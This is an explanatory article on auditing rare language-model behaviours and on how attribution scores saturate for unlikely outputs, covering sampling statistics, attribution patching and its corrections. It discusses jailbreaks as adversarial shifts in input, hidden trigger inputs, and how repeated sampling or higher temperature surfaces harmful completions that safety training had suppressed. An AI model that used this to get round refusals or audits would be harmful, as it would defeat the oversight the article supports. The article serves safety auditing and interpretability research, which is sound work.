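# Explaining and auditing behaviours that a language model assigns very low probability

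## What does it mean for a model to assign a behaviour a very low probability?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude draw one fragment at random according to those probabilities, add it to the text, and repeat until the answer is complete, so the same question can get different answers. Developers try hard to prevent some of the possible answers, such as instructions for making a weapon. Safety training makes these answers unlikely, often extremely so, but rarely impossible. A popular assistant answers so many questions that an answer with a one-in-a-million chance will turn up regularly.

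Attribution means trying to explain an output by dividing responsibility for it among the words of the prompt, the internal components of the model, or the examples in its training data. In its simplest form, a researcher deletes a word from the prompt, runs the model again, and records how much the target score, a number that measures the output, has changed. If the word mattered, the score should drop. But when the score is the probability of a very unlikely output, it starts near zero and can barely drop, which can make it seem that nothing in the prompt mattered.

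Auditing means searching a model for harmful behaviour, usually before its release. An auditor wants examples of the behaviour and an estimate of how often it occurs, and usually gets both by running the model many times and reading the results. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that an evaluation might cover thousands of examples while a deployed model might process billions of queries a day, so the evaluation can easily miss rare behaviours. A jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round safety training) might fail thousands of times in testing and then work after a million attempts in the real world.

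### From logits to probabilities

Tokens are fragments of text, such as words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. For every token in the vocabulary, the model computes a raw score called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

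For example, a model with a vocabulary of only three tokens is about to reply to a request it should refuse. Its logits are 10 for "Sorry", 6 for "Perhaps" and −4 for "Sure". Their exponentials are about 22,026, 403 and 0.018, which sum to about 22,430. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the probabilities below.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds | Probability at temperature 2 |
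|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 10 | 0.982 | −0.018 | 4.00 | 0.880 |
| Perhaps | 6 | 0.018 | −4.02 | −4.00 | 0.119 |
| Sure | −4 | 0.00000082 | −14.02 | −14.02 | 0.00080 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability p. The log-odds is the logarithm of p/(1−p), the probability that the token appears divided by the probability that it does not. The two are nearly equal for a rare token, because 1−p is nearly 1, but they differ more for a likely token, as the row for "Sorry" shows.

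Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising the logit of "Sure" alone by 1 raises its log-odds by exactly 1. This multiplies its probability by about 2.7, but the absolute increase is small, from 0.8 in a million to 2.2 in a million.

Sampling software divides every logit by a setting called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the logits unchanged. A temperature of 2 halves them, which narrows the gaps between them and makes "Sure" nearly a thousand times more likely, although nothing inside the model has changed. Temperatures below 1 widen the gaps. At temperature 0, by convention, the software takes the token with the largest logit, which makes the output deterministic. So a statement about how probable an output is has to specify the sampling settings.

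Softmax gives every token some probability, because an exponential is never exactly zero. Some systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which makes those tokens impossible. Without such a cut-off, a model could in principle produce any text, so it's more informative to ask how often it would produce a given text than whether it could.

### Tokens, responses and behaviours

The probability of an exact response is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If every token in a 200-token response had a probability of 0.9, the whole response would have a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Almost any long text is therefore very improbable as an exact string, including common responses such as polite refusals. So a tiny probability for one particular harmful paragraph is not evidence that harmful responses are rare.

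An auditor cares about the probability of a behaviour, meaning the total probability of all responses that meet some criterion, however they are worded. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of a query as the probability that a response sampled from the model is one that a judge marks as harmful. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. The paper uses a classifier that scores each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and it counts scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. A different threshold would give a different probability of "harm" for the same model, so the measured probability depends on the criterion as well as the model.

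Nobody can compute the sum directly, because there are too many possible responses. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies small research models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which already allows more than 10⁹³⁶ different responses of 200 tokens. The probability of a telling first token is not a reliable substitute, since a reply that opens with "Sure" may go on to decline, and one that opens with "Sorry" may apologise for the delay and then give the full instructions. In the three-token example, 0.8 in a million is therefore the probability of a word, and the probability of compliance could be higher or lower.

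### Rare inputs and rare responses

Suppose that two models each misbehave once in a million queries. Model A has a trigger. One query in a million happens to contain a certain odd combination of words, and to that query it gives a harmful response every time. Model B has no trigger: whatever anyone asks, each response has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. The two have the same rate, where the rate is the probability of the behaviour under a stated distribution of inputs and a stated way of sampling responses. In symbols,

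rate = Σ D(c) × P(behaviour | c),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs c, and D(c) is the probability that c is the input that arrives. In Model A the smallness sits in D(c), and in Model B it sits in P(behaviour | c).

Wu and Hilton isolate Model A's problem by running their models at temperature 0, so a given input either produces the target token or does not, and the only randomness is in which input is drawn. Angell and colleagues isolate Model B's problem by holding the query fixed and sampling responses at temperature 1. Safety-trained models that refuse a harmful request on a single try do sometimes answer it when the researchers sample thousands of replies, so this problem occurs in practice.

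The two models call for different audits. An auditor could ask Model A the same ordinary question a billion times and learn nothing about the trigger, so it is more useful to vary the inputs or, better, to search for the trigger directly. Once the auditor finds it, the failure can be repeated on demand, which makes the model easier to study and to misuse. For Model B, the auditor needs a great many responses to the same question, or a way to make the harmful response more common while tracking by how much. Searching over inputs doesn't help. Even after seeing the failure once, the auditor may need another million tries to see it again.

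In real models, the probability of a behaviour depends on both the query and the randomness in the response. If one query in a thousand has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful response, and the rest have none, the overall probability is one in a million. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, with no attempt at a jailbreak, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so the input matters a good deal even when the randomness is in the response.

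The mixture also affects how an auditor should allocate a fixed number of samples. The best way to estimate the overall rate is to take one response to each of many fresh queries, because repeated responses to one query all share whatever is peculiar to that query. But a single response to a query with a one-in-a-thousand risk will be safe 999 times out of 1,000. Angell and colleagues object to the usual practice of sampling one or a few responses per input because it can give false assurance that the model handles a particular request safely.

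### The arithmetic of scale

UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, which covers a study by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, reports that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, or about 29,000 a second. Samaa TV's *ChatGPT hits 700m weekly users over 4x from last year* gives OpenAI's own figure for that August as more than three billion a day across all versions of the product, including business plans. Weekly users have since grown from about 700 million to the 1.2 billion reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), so three billion messages a day is probably an underestimate for late 2026. Even at that rate, ChatGPT receives a billion messages every eight hours.

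If a behaviour occurs at a rate p per query, the expected number of events in n queries is np, so a rate of one in a million over a billion queries gives 1,000 expected events. The chance of at least one event is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, which is very close to 1 − e^(−np) when p is small. When np is 1,000, this chance is less than 1 by only about 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵.

The expected number of events, np, is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one event when np is near 1. A million queries a day at one in a million gives one expected event a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days bring more than one event and more than a third bring none. Angell and colleagues use this case in a footnote and approximate the chance of at least one event by np, which would make it 1. That approximation is good only when np is well below 1. The 63% figure, unlike the expected count,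 also assumes that the events are independent. This assumption can fail when users copy prompts from one another and the harmful responses arrive in clusters.

Suppose an auditor runs n independent trials, drawn from the distribution of interest, and never sees the behaviour. A model that produces the behaviour at rate p gives a clean run of n trials with probability (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the rate, because a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance if the true rate were any higher. Ten thousand clean trials therefore give a bound of 3 in 10,000, which is compatible with 300,000 harmful responses in a billion queries. The true rate may be far lower, but the clean run can't show it. As Wu and Hilton point out, when the probability is well below 1/n, the observed fraction is almost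 always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

Estimating a behaviour's rate takes more samples than bounding the rate. If the behaviour has probability p and an auditor draws n samples, the expected count is np. The count typically varies by about √(np) between runs of the test, so the relative error is about 1/√(np). For a relative error of 10%, the auditor needs about 100 instances of the behaviour, which takes about 100/p samples.

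| Rate | Expected events per billion queries | Clean trials needed to bound the rate at this level | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 3 billion | 100 billion |

These figures are for direct sampling, which means running the model as it is and counting how often the behaviour occurs. A judge also has to grade every sample. Even showing that a behaviour is rarer than one in a billion takes about as many samples as ChatGPT had messages in a day in August 2025. Estimating a one-in-a-billion probability to within 10% takes about as many as it had in a month.

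### How a rare event becomes common

The probability p depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the model, and that distribution changes. Wu and Hilton give this as the main reason to worry about rare failures. Training adjusts a model to do well on average over its training data. An input that almost never occurs in that data contributes almost nothing to the average, so a very bad response to it can remain after training. The input may then become more common when a company puts the model into a new product or a different population starts to use it.

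The shift can be far larger when somebody is looking for the failure. Suppose a trigger phrase occurs in one query in a billion until a user discovers it and posts it on a forum. If one query in 10,000 then contains the phrase, the rate has risen by a factor of 100,000 without any change to the model. An audit that correctly measured the old rate would not have predicted the new one. Wu and Hilton give jailbreaks as an example of this adversarial kind of shift.

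Rare responses to ordinary queries can also become likely without a trigger. Raising the temperature can make them more probable, as it did for "Sure" in the three-token example. Repeating the request makes them more likely to appear at least once. If a request has a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, a script that submits it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

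## Why do explanation scores shrink towards zero for unlikely outputs?

The target score for an unlikely output may barely change when a researcher alters the prompt or the model. This can happen because the score itself is almost flat when the output is rare, in which case switching to a different score fixes the problem. It can also happen because some part of the network between the alteration and the output is flat, which no choice of score can fix. Researchers call both problems saturation.

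### The slopes of three scores

Let z be the logit of the target token, and suppose that the logits of all the other tokens stay fixed. Rearranging the softmax formula gives

log-odds = z − ln(Σ e^(logit)), summing over the other tokens only.

The sum does not include z, so raising z by 1 always raises the log-odds by 1. The probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), so its slope with respect to z is p(1−p). Dividing that by p gives the slope of ln p, 1−p. For a one-in-a-million token, the slope of the probability is therefore about 0.000001, while the slopes of the log-probability and the log-odds are 0.999999 and 1.

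Suppose a word in the prompt adds ln 10 (about 2.30) to the target's logit, which multiplies its odds by ten. The effect on each score depends on the target's probability without that word.

| Starting probability | New probability | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.409 | 0.598 | 2.303 |
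| 0.999999 | 0.9999999 | 0.0000009 | 0.0000009 | 2.303 |

The word has the same effect on the odds in every row, but it changes the rare token's probability about 45,000 times less than that of the token that started at 0.5.

The log-probability still changes noticeably when a rare output becomes more or less likely, but it barely changes for a near-certain output, which can be a problem when explaining a refusal. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.999999, and an auditor wants to know which words in the request cause the refusal. Deleting one of those words might make compliance ten times more likely. The log-probability of refusing would fall by only 0.000009, while the log-probability of complying would rise by 2.3. If these are the only two outcomes, their log-odds are negatives of each other, so the log-odds gives an effect of the same size whichever outcome the auditor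 chooses to explain.

### When a different score changes the ranking

For methods that use gradients at a single input, switching from probability to log-probability makes the scores larger but leaves their order unchanged. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each feature (a word or an internal component). By the chain rule, the slope of the probability p with respect to any feature is p times the slope of ln p. Since p is the same for every feature, the two gradients differ only in scale, and a heat map that scales its colours to the largest value would look the same under both. The gradient of the log-odds is the gradient of ln p divided by 1−p, so it gives the same ranking too. The raw logit can rank features differently because it leaves out what happens to the other tokens.

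Rankings by probability and by log-probability can disagree when a method makes changes of a finite size, such as deleting a word. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million. Deleting word A cuts this to one in a billion, and deleting word B raises it to one in 100,000. In probability, A's effect is a fall of about 0.000001 and B's is a rise of 0.000009, so B looks nine times as important. In log-probability, A's effect is −6.9 and B's is +2.3, so A looks three times as important. The probability can't fall by more than the one in a million it started with, but it can rise by nearly 1. Ranking words by the size of the change in probability therefore favours those that were suppressing the output over those that were producing it. If every deletion lowers the probability, the order stays the same but the gaps between scores shrink, so that a thousandfold cut and a tenfold cut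 differ by only about 10%.

Methods that add up gradients along a path from one input to another can also rank features differently depending on whether they explain the probability or the log-probability. Suppose the first half of a path raises the output's probability from 0.000001 to 0.0001, and the second half raises it to 0.01. The log-probability rises by 4.6 in each half, but 99% of the rise in probability happens in the second half. An explanation of the probability therefore gives almost no credit to features that raise it mainly in the first half.

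Averaging the gradient of p over prompts has a similar effect. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of ln p, so each prompt is weighted by the probability it gives the output. If one prompt in a hundred gives the output a probability of 0.01 and the other 99 give it 0.000001, that one prompt gets 99% of the weight, and the average mostly reflects that prompt.

### Rounding and noise

Rounding is more of a problem for probabilities close to 1 than for very small gradients. Computers store very small numbers about as precisely, relative to their size, as ordinary ones, so a gradient of 0.000001 isn't automatically lost. But in the common 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so a refusal with a probability of 0.999999999 rounds to exactly 1. Its log-probability becomes 0, and software that computes the gradient from the rounded value also gets 0. Many large models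 run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which even 0.999 rounds to 1. Software can avoid this by calculating the log-odds from the logits in a more precise format, without computing the probability first.

Rounding can also change the size of a measured improvement for ordinary outputs. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) tested a way to improve attribution scores on Google's Gemma-2-9B. Their method cut the average error by 17% to 26%, depending on the task. The cut was 10% to 23% when they rescored the same estimates with the final step in 64-bit arithmetic, which reduces rounding error.

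Noise can also hide a small score, and a fixed cut-off can exclude it. If a researcher estimates probabilities by counting samples, a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 will usually go unnoticed, because the output won't appear in the samples before or after the change. Cut-offs are a problem when researchers look for a model's circuit for a task, meaning the small set of components and connections that produces the behaviour. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the automated tool ACDC tests whether altering each connection changes the score by more than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.01 on the probability, no connection that supports a one-in-a-million output could pass.

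### Flat regions inside the network

Most chatbots run on transformers, networks whose layers contain attention heads and neurons. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a neuron computes a number from the information at a single token. The output of either is called its activation. The slope of a target score with respect to an activation equals the slope of the score with respect to the log-odds times the slope of the log-odds with respect to the activation. Choosing a different score changes only the first of these two slopes, so if the second is zero, the product is zero for all three scores.

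Attention is one source of near-zero scores. Each head has its own softmax, which divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it reads. The slope of a weight a with respect to its own attention logit is a(1−a), the same formula as for output probabilities. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9999. The slope is then about 0.0001, so the gradient predicts that lowering this token's attention logit by 15 would reduce the weight by 0.0015. The actual reduction would be 0.997, leaving a weight of about 0.003.

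Inactive neurons are another cause. A common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs zero for any negative input, so its slope there is exactly zero, even if a somewhat larger change in the input would switch it on. Newer models tend to use smoother functions, but these also have almost flat stretches.

Components can also compensate for one another. Suppose an attention head divides its weight equally between two tokens that both carry the value 3, and gives almost none to a third that carries 0. Its output, the weighted average, is 3. Suppressing either of the first two tokens moves its weight to the other and leaves the output at 3, so the slope for each is almost zero even though the output depends on the pair. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a firing squad in which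 either soldier's shot would kill the prisoner. It proposes raising the temperature of the attention softmax, but only while calculating gradients. If the three attention logits are 10, 10 and 0, a temperature of 10 changes the weights from about 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Suppressing either of the first two tokens then moves some weight to the third, which lowers the calculated output, so the slope is no longer close to zero.

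The last source is cancellation. A component may raise the log-odds by 1.00 through its direct connection to the output and lower them by 0.95 indirectly, through later layers, so its true effect is 0.05. If a linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, one twentieth of the true effect.

Flat regions may be especially common for outputs that safety training has suppressed, since several components could each be enough to keep the output unlikely. The experiments described in the rest of this section do not settle whether this is true, because they mostly use correct answers to simple tasks and none of their targets were chosen for being improbable.

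### Attribution patching

Activation patching is the standard way to measure what an internal component does. It uses a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that differ in one detail. A common clean prompt is a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to", which the model should complete with "Ann". The corrupted prompt might replace the second "Tom" with a third name. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores every activation, then runs the clean prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the corrupted run. The component's effect is the resulting change in the target score.

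This measurement is exact, so gradient saturation does not distort it, but it needs a separate run for every component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion separate neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects at once:

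estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × slope of the target score at the clean activation.

The estimate needs one ordinary run on each prompt and one backward pass, which calculates the slopes for every component at once. It is exact if the score responds linearly. In a flat region the slope is near zero, so the estimate is also near zero, even if the true effect is large.

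Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested attribution patching on four open research models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used the negative log-probability of the correct next token as the target score and counted how many runs each method needed to find and confirm the most important components. Attribution patching beat all the other shortcuts they tried, but it missed some important components. They traced these misses to saturated attention and to cancellation. A brief check with other target scores gave similar rankings.

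They proposed a repair for each fault. An attention head calculates its attention logits by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each token it can read. When the patched component is a query or a key, their first repair recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example above, it would give the actual fall of 0.997 instead of the predicted 0.0015. To recalculate a token's attention weight, their algorithm adds the change in its attention logit to the log-odds of the weight, which also avoids numerical overflow. Applying the repair to all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

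The other repair, GradDrop, addresses cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. It runs one extra backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer, and then averages the absolute values of the estimates. When the two effects nearly cancel, blocking the indirect route reveals the direct effect. On one test prompt, GradDrop recovered the most influential neurons that the original method had missed. It helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations tended to be specific to individual prompts.

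Neither repair guarantees that nothing is missed, so Kramár and colleagues added a statistical check. It patches random groups of the remaining components and puts an upper bound on the largest effect hidden among them. They tested whether the estimated effects ranked components correctly, but not how close the estimates were to the true effects. They chose their test prompts partly because the smallest model gave the target token a high probability.

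### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients is an older answer to saturation, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017. Since the slope at the actual input may be unrepresentative, the method averages slopes taken on the way there:

1. Choose a baseline to compare the input with, such as a blank input.
2. Mark several evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the input.
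3. Calculate the gradient of the target score at each point, and average the gradients.
4. Multiply each feature's average slope by the difference between its values in the input and the baseline.

For example, suppose a score equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The slope at the input is zero, so the gradient attributes nothing to x, although x is the only reason the score is 1 and not 0. Five points on the line from the baseline to the input, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, have slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.4, by the distance of 2 gives 0.8. With more points, the result approaches the true difference of 1.

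*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines completeness as the requirement that attributions sum to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. Meeting this requirement doesn't make up for a poorly chosen target score. If an output has a probability of one in a million at the input and one in a billion at the baseline, the attributions sum to less than one in a million when the score is probability, but to 6.9 when it is log-probability.

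In 2024 Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov combined path averaging with attribution patching in a method called EAP-IG, which rates each connection between components. It takes the difference between the sending component's clean and corrupted activations, and multiplies it by the average slope of the score at the receiving component, taken over several points between the two prompts.

The gradient can still be close to zero along parts of a straight path. Zhang, Dong and colleagues tracked the gradient for one connection in the small model GPT-2 and found that it was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path, so those parts contributed almost nothing to the score. Their method, EAP-GP, uses the model's output to determine the path. At each step, it measures how far the model's output is from its output with the corrupted activation, then moves the activation in the direction that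 closes this gap fastest.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks. For each task they kept the highest-scoring connections, corrupted all the others, and measured how much of the model's normal performance remained. With 97.5% of connections corrupted in the name-completion task, the circuit from EAP-GP kept 80.1% of the performance, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for plain attribution patching. On an easier task, completing a year with a later one, all three kept more than 96%. EAP-GP took nearly five times as long as EAP-IG, and using more than five steps sometimes made its circuits worse. The tests covered only GPT-2 models, of up to 1.5 billion parameters. EAP-GP also follows a curved path but still multiplies the average slope by the straight-line difference, so completeness need not hold.

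A circuit can do well on such a test without being the only possible explanation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces gradients with a different rule for passing credit backwards. They used 1,000 examples from each of six tasks on five models. The two methods' scores for the same components on the same example correlated at only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Disabling the EAP-IG circuit for a task reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits for other tasks did. The models performed better than chance on these tasks, so a strong signal alone doesn't make an explanation specific.

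### Correcting for curvature

Attribution patching goes wrong when the score's response curves between the clean and corrupted activations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate the leading part of the error and add it back. If δ is the change in a component's activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, the corrected estimate is

slope · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

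The matrix would be too large to store for a big model, but the method can calculate the extra term without the full matrix. One backward pass finds the slope, and another finds how the slope changes in the direction of δ.

Earlier fixes focused on the patched component or the operation next to it, but Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network. Across three model families, curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

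The correction relies on the response being roughly parabolic over the distance δ. When δ is too large for that, the correction can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also divide the change into several steps and correct each one. They tested both versions on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, using the log-probability of the correct next token. The table gives the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

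| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, completing names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, completing names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

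The correction worked well for completing names, apart from the one-step overshoot on Pythia-410M. It helped much less with factual recall, where more than half the error range remained on the largest model. In one successful case on GPT-2, attribution patching ranked the seventh most important attention head 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also tested the raised-temperature approach of Edin and colleagues, in its full form with two further changes to the backward pass. On 12 of 13 tasks, it estimated the effects of individual components less accurately than plain attribution patching. They point out that its designers had a different aim, to find faithful circuits.

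Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to get a warning score. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The correction also fails on perfectly flat stretches, because they have no curvature. When a ReLU is switched off, both terms of the formula are zero, so a single correction adds nothing.

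The formula also shows why a good target score still matters. Suppose a component adds 10 to the logit of a one-in-a-million token, raising its probability by about 0.0216. With probability as the target, the slope alone gives a rise of 0.00001. Adding the curvature term gives 0.00006, which is still 360 times too small. With log-odds as the target, the slope alone gives the correct rise of 10, because log-odds increase linearly with the token's logit.

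Zhang, Zheng and Wang take a more empirical approach in Guided-AP, the method from the rounding test. It measures a small, varied sample of components exactly, finds the median error of their estimates, and adds that median to the estimates for all the unmeasured components. This works because many errors on a given prompt have the same sign. Guided-AP then uses the remaining computing time to take exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer, it beat using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates, by the 17% to 26% already mentioned on Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

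Another version of the method learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct the component's average effect over a set of new ones. On factual recall this removed 75% to 79% of the error, but on name completion with one Qwen model it increased the error by 52%. For rare outputs, the single-prompt version is also likely to miss components whose large effects are hidden by saturation. Their estimates are small, so the method is unlikely to choose them for an exact measurement, and it adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate, which doesn't change their order.

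### Replacing tangents with secants

A gradient is the slope of a tangent, which touches a curve at one point. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses secants, which join two points on the curve. Passing finite differences back through a network dates back to DeepLIFT (2017). DeltaTrace extends this method to the operations in current language models and explains the log-probability of a whole response.

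DeltaTrace scores the same fixed response in two runs, one with the original prompt and one with the words under study replaced by an end-of-text marker. It then works backwards through the network from the difference in the response's log-probability. At each operation with a single input, it divides the change in the output by the change in the input and uses the result in place of the ordinary slope. For the score that levelled off at 1, this slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives exactly 1. When an operation multiplies two quantities that both change, the method splits the effect of their joint change equally between them. At the start of the network, it multiplies each word's slope by the change in that word's numerical representation. The results add up to the measured difference in log-probability.

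The rule for softmax uses the conversion between log-probability and probability. For a very small change, the change in p is p times the change in ln p. For a finite change from p₀ to p₁, the exact conversion factor is

(p₁ − p₀) / (ln p₁ − ln p₀),

which mathematicians call the logarithmic mean and which always lies between p₀ and p₁. For a rise from 0.000001 to 0.00001, it is about 0.0000039. The rule also allows for the fact that raising one probability must lower others. In the saturated attention head, where the weight fell by 0.997 when its logit fell by 15, the tangent had a slope of 0.0001. The finite rule gives about 0.066, which reproduces the whole fall.

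Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. In one test, they masked the highest-ranked words in stages and recorded how quickly the response's score fell. On the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. In four tasks that required following a chain of variable assignments, it recovered an average of 88% of the relevant words, while FlashTrace, another recent method, recovered 77%. The two methods took about the same computing time. On the newer Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace in the masking test on 9 of 13 tasks.

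In the masking test, DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace when the model had to find several values under one label, but worse when it had to look up several different labels in a long text. With eight labels, the tenth of words that DeltaTrace scored highest contained only 14% of the relevant evidence on Qwen3-8B, although FlashTrace's contained 8%. The scores also depend on the masked prompt used as the reference. If masking the words leaves the log-probability of an unlikely response almost unchanged, the scores must sum to almost zero, however exact the rules are. That can happen because the words had no effect, or because some raised the log-probability as much as others lowered it. The signed scores for individual words can help to distinguish the two cases, but each word's score still depends on the convention for dividing joint effects.

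## Should an explanation target the logit, the log-odds, the log-probability or the probability?

Even if a method measured every effect exactly, the researcher would still have to decide which score to explain. The choice can change which components look important.

Three hypothetical components each act separately on the earlier model, whose logits are 10 for "Sorry", 6 for "Perhaps" and −4 for "Sure". Component A raises the logit of "Sure" by 3 and that of "Sorry" by 2. Component B lowers only the logit of "Sorry", by 3. Component C lowers the logit of "Sure" by 5.

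| Change in | Component A | Component B | Component C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Sure" | +3 | 0 | −5 |
| Logit of "Sure" minus logit of "Sorry" | +1 | +3 | −5 |
| Logit of "Sure" minus logit of "Perhaps" | +3 | 0 | −5 |
| Log-probability of "Sure" | +1.02 | +2.70 | −5.00 |
| Log-odds of "Sure" | +1.02 | +2.70 | −5.00 |
| Probability of "Sure", per million | +1.4 | +11.4 | −0.8 |

A raises the raw logit of "Sure" and B leaves it unchanged, but B raises the log-odds and the probability of "Sure" more than A does. C has the largest effect on every score except the probability, where it has the smallest, because a probability of 0.8 in a million cannot fall by more than 0.8 in a million.

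### Raw logits

Logits are attractive mainly because the contributions of a model's components add up. Each attention head and each layer of neurons in a transformer adds a vector to a running total called the residual stream. Apart from a rescaling step, the logits are a linear function of the final total, so a researcher can calculate how much each component directly added to a token's logit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) argues that this makes logits the natural unit for transformers, since a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit but not to a probability.

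The weakness of a raw logit is that its zero point is arbitrary. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a token's logit can rise while its probability falls, if other tokens' logits rise more. A common remedy is to subtract the mean logit over the whole vocabulary. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) does this so that its scores reflect how much a component raises the token's probability.

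Subtracting the average logit can still mislead when the output is rare. The average counts every token equally, but the softmax gives most of the weight to the few likely ones. Suppose a component adds 3 to the logit of "Sure" and 5 to the logit of "Sorry" in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and changes nothing else. The average logit rises by only 0.00016, so the centred logit of "Sure" still rises by almost 3. But if "Sorry" already had nearly all the probability, "Sure" becomes about seven times less likely.

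Explaining a single logit also misses the contribution of a component like B, which helps the target only by weakening a rival. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, saw signs of this on the name-completion task. They ranked the attention heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by their contribution to the correct name's logit, switched them all off, and restored them from the top of the ranking down. The name's probability rose to more than 140% of its normal level, then fell as components that opposed it were restored. They attributed the fall partly to approximation errors and partly to explaining the logit, which leaves out gains from suppressing rival tokens. Across 1,024 attention heads, the scores still had a correlation of 0.80 with the effects measured by exact activation patching.

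This blind spot matters for a safety-trained model, because weakening the refusal may be one of the main ways to make compliance more likely.

### Choosing an alternative output

A logit difference is the target's logit minus the logit of a chosen alternative. It is additive, as logits are, but it has no arbitrary zero, because any amount added to both logits cancels. It also equals the difference between the two log-probabilities.

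When scores disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, partly because it ignores components that affect both answers equally. In the name-completion task, some components raise the logits of all names because a name should come next. Taking the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" cancels that effect and isolates the components that choose between the two names. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which Yin and Neubig found that explaining why a model produced one token rather than another gave more interpretable results than explaining the produced token alone.

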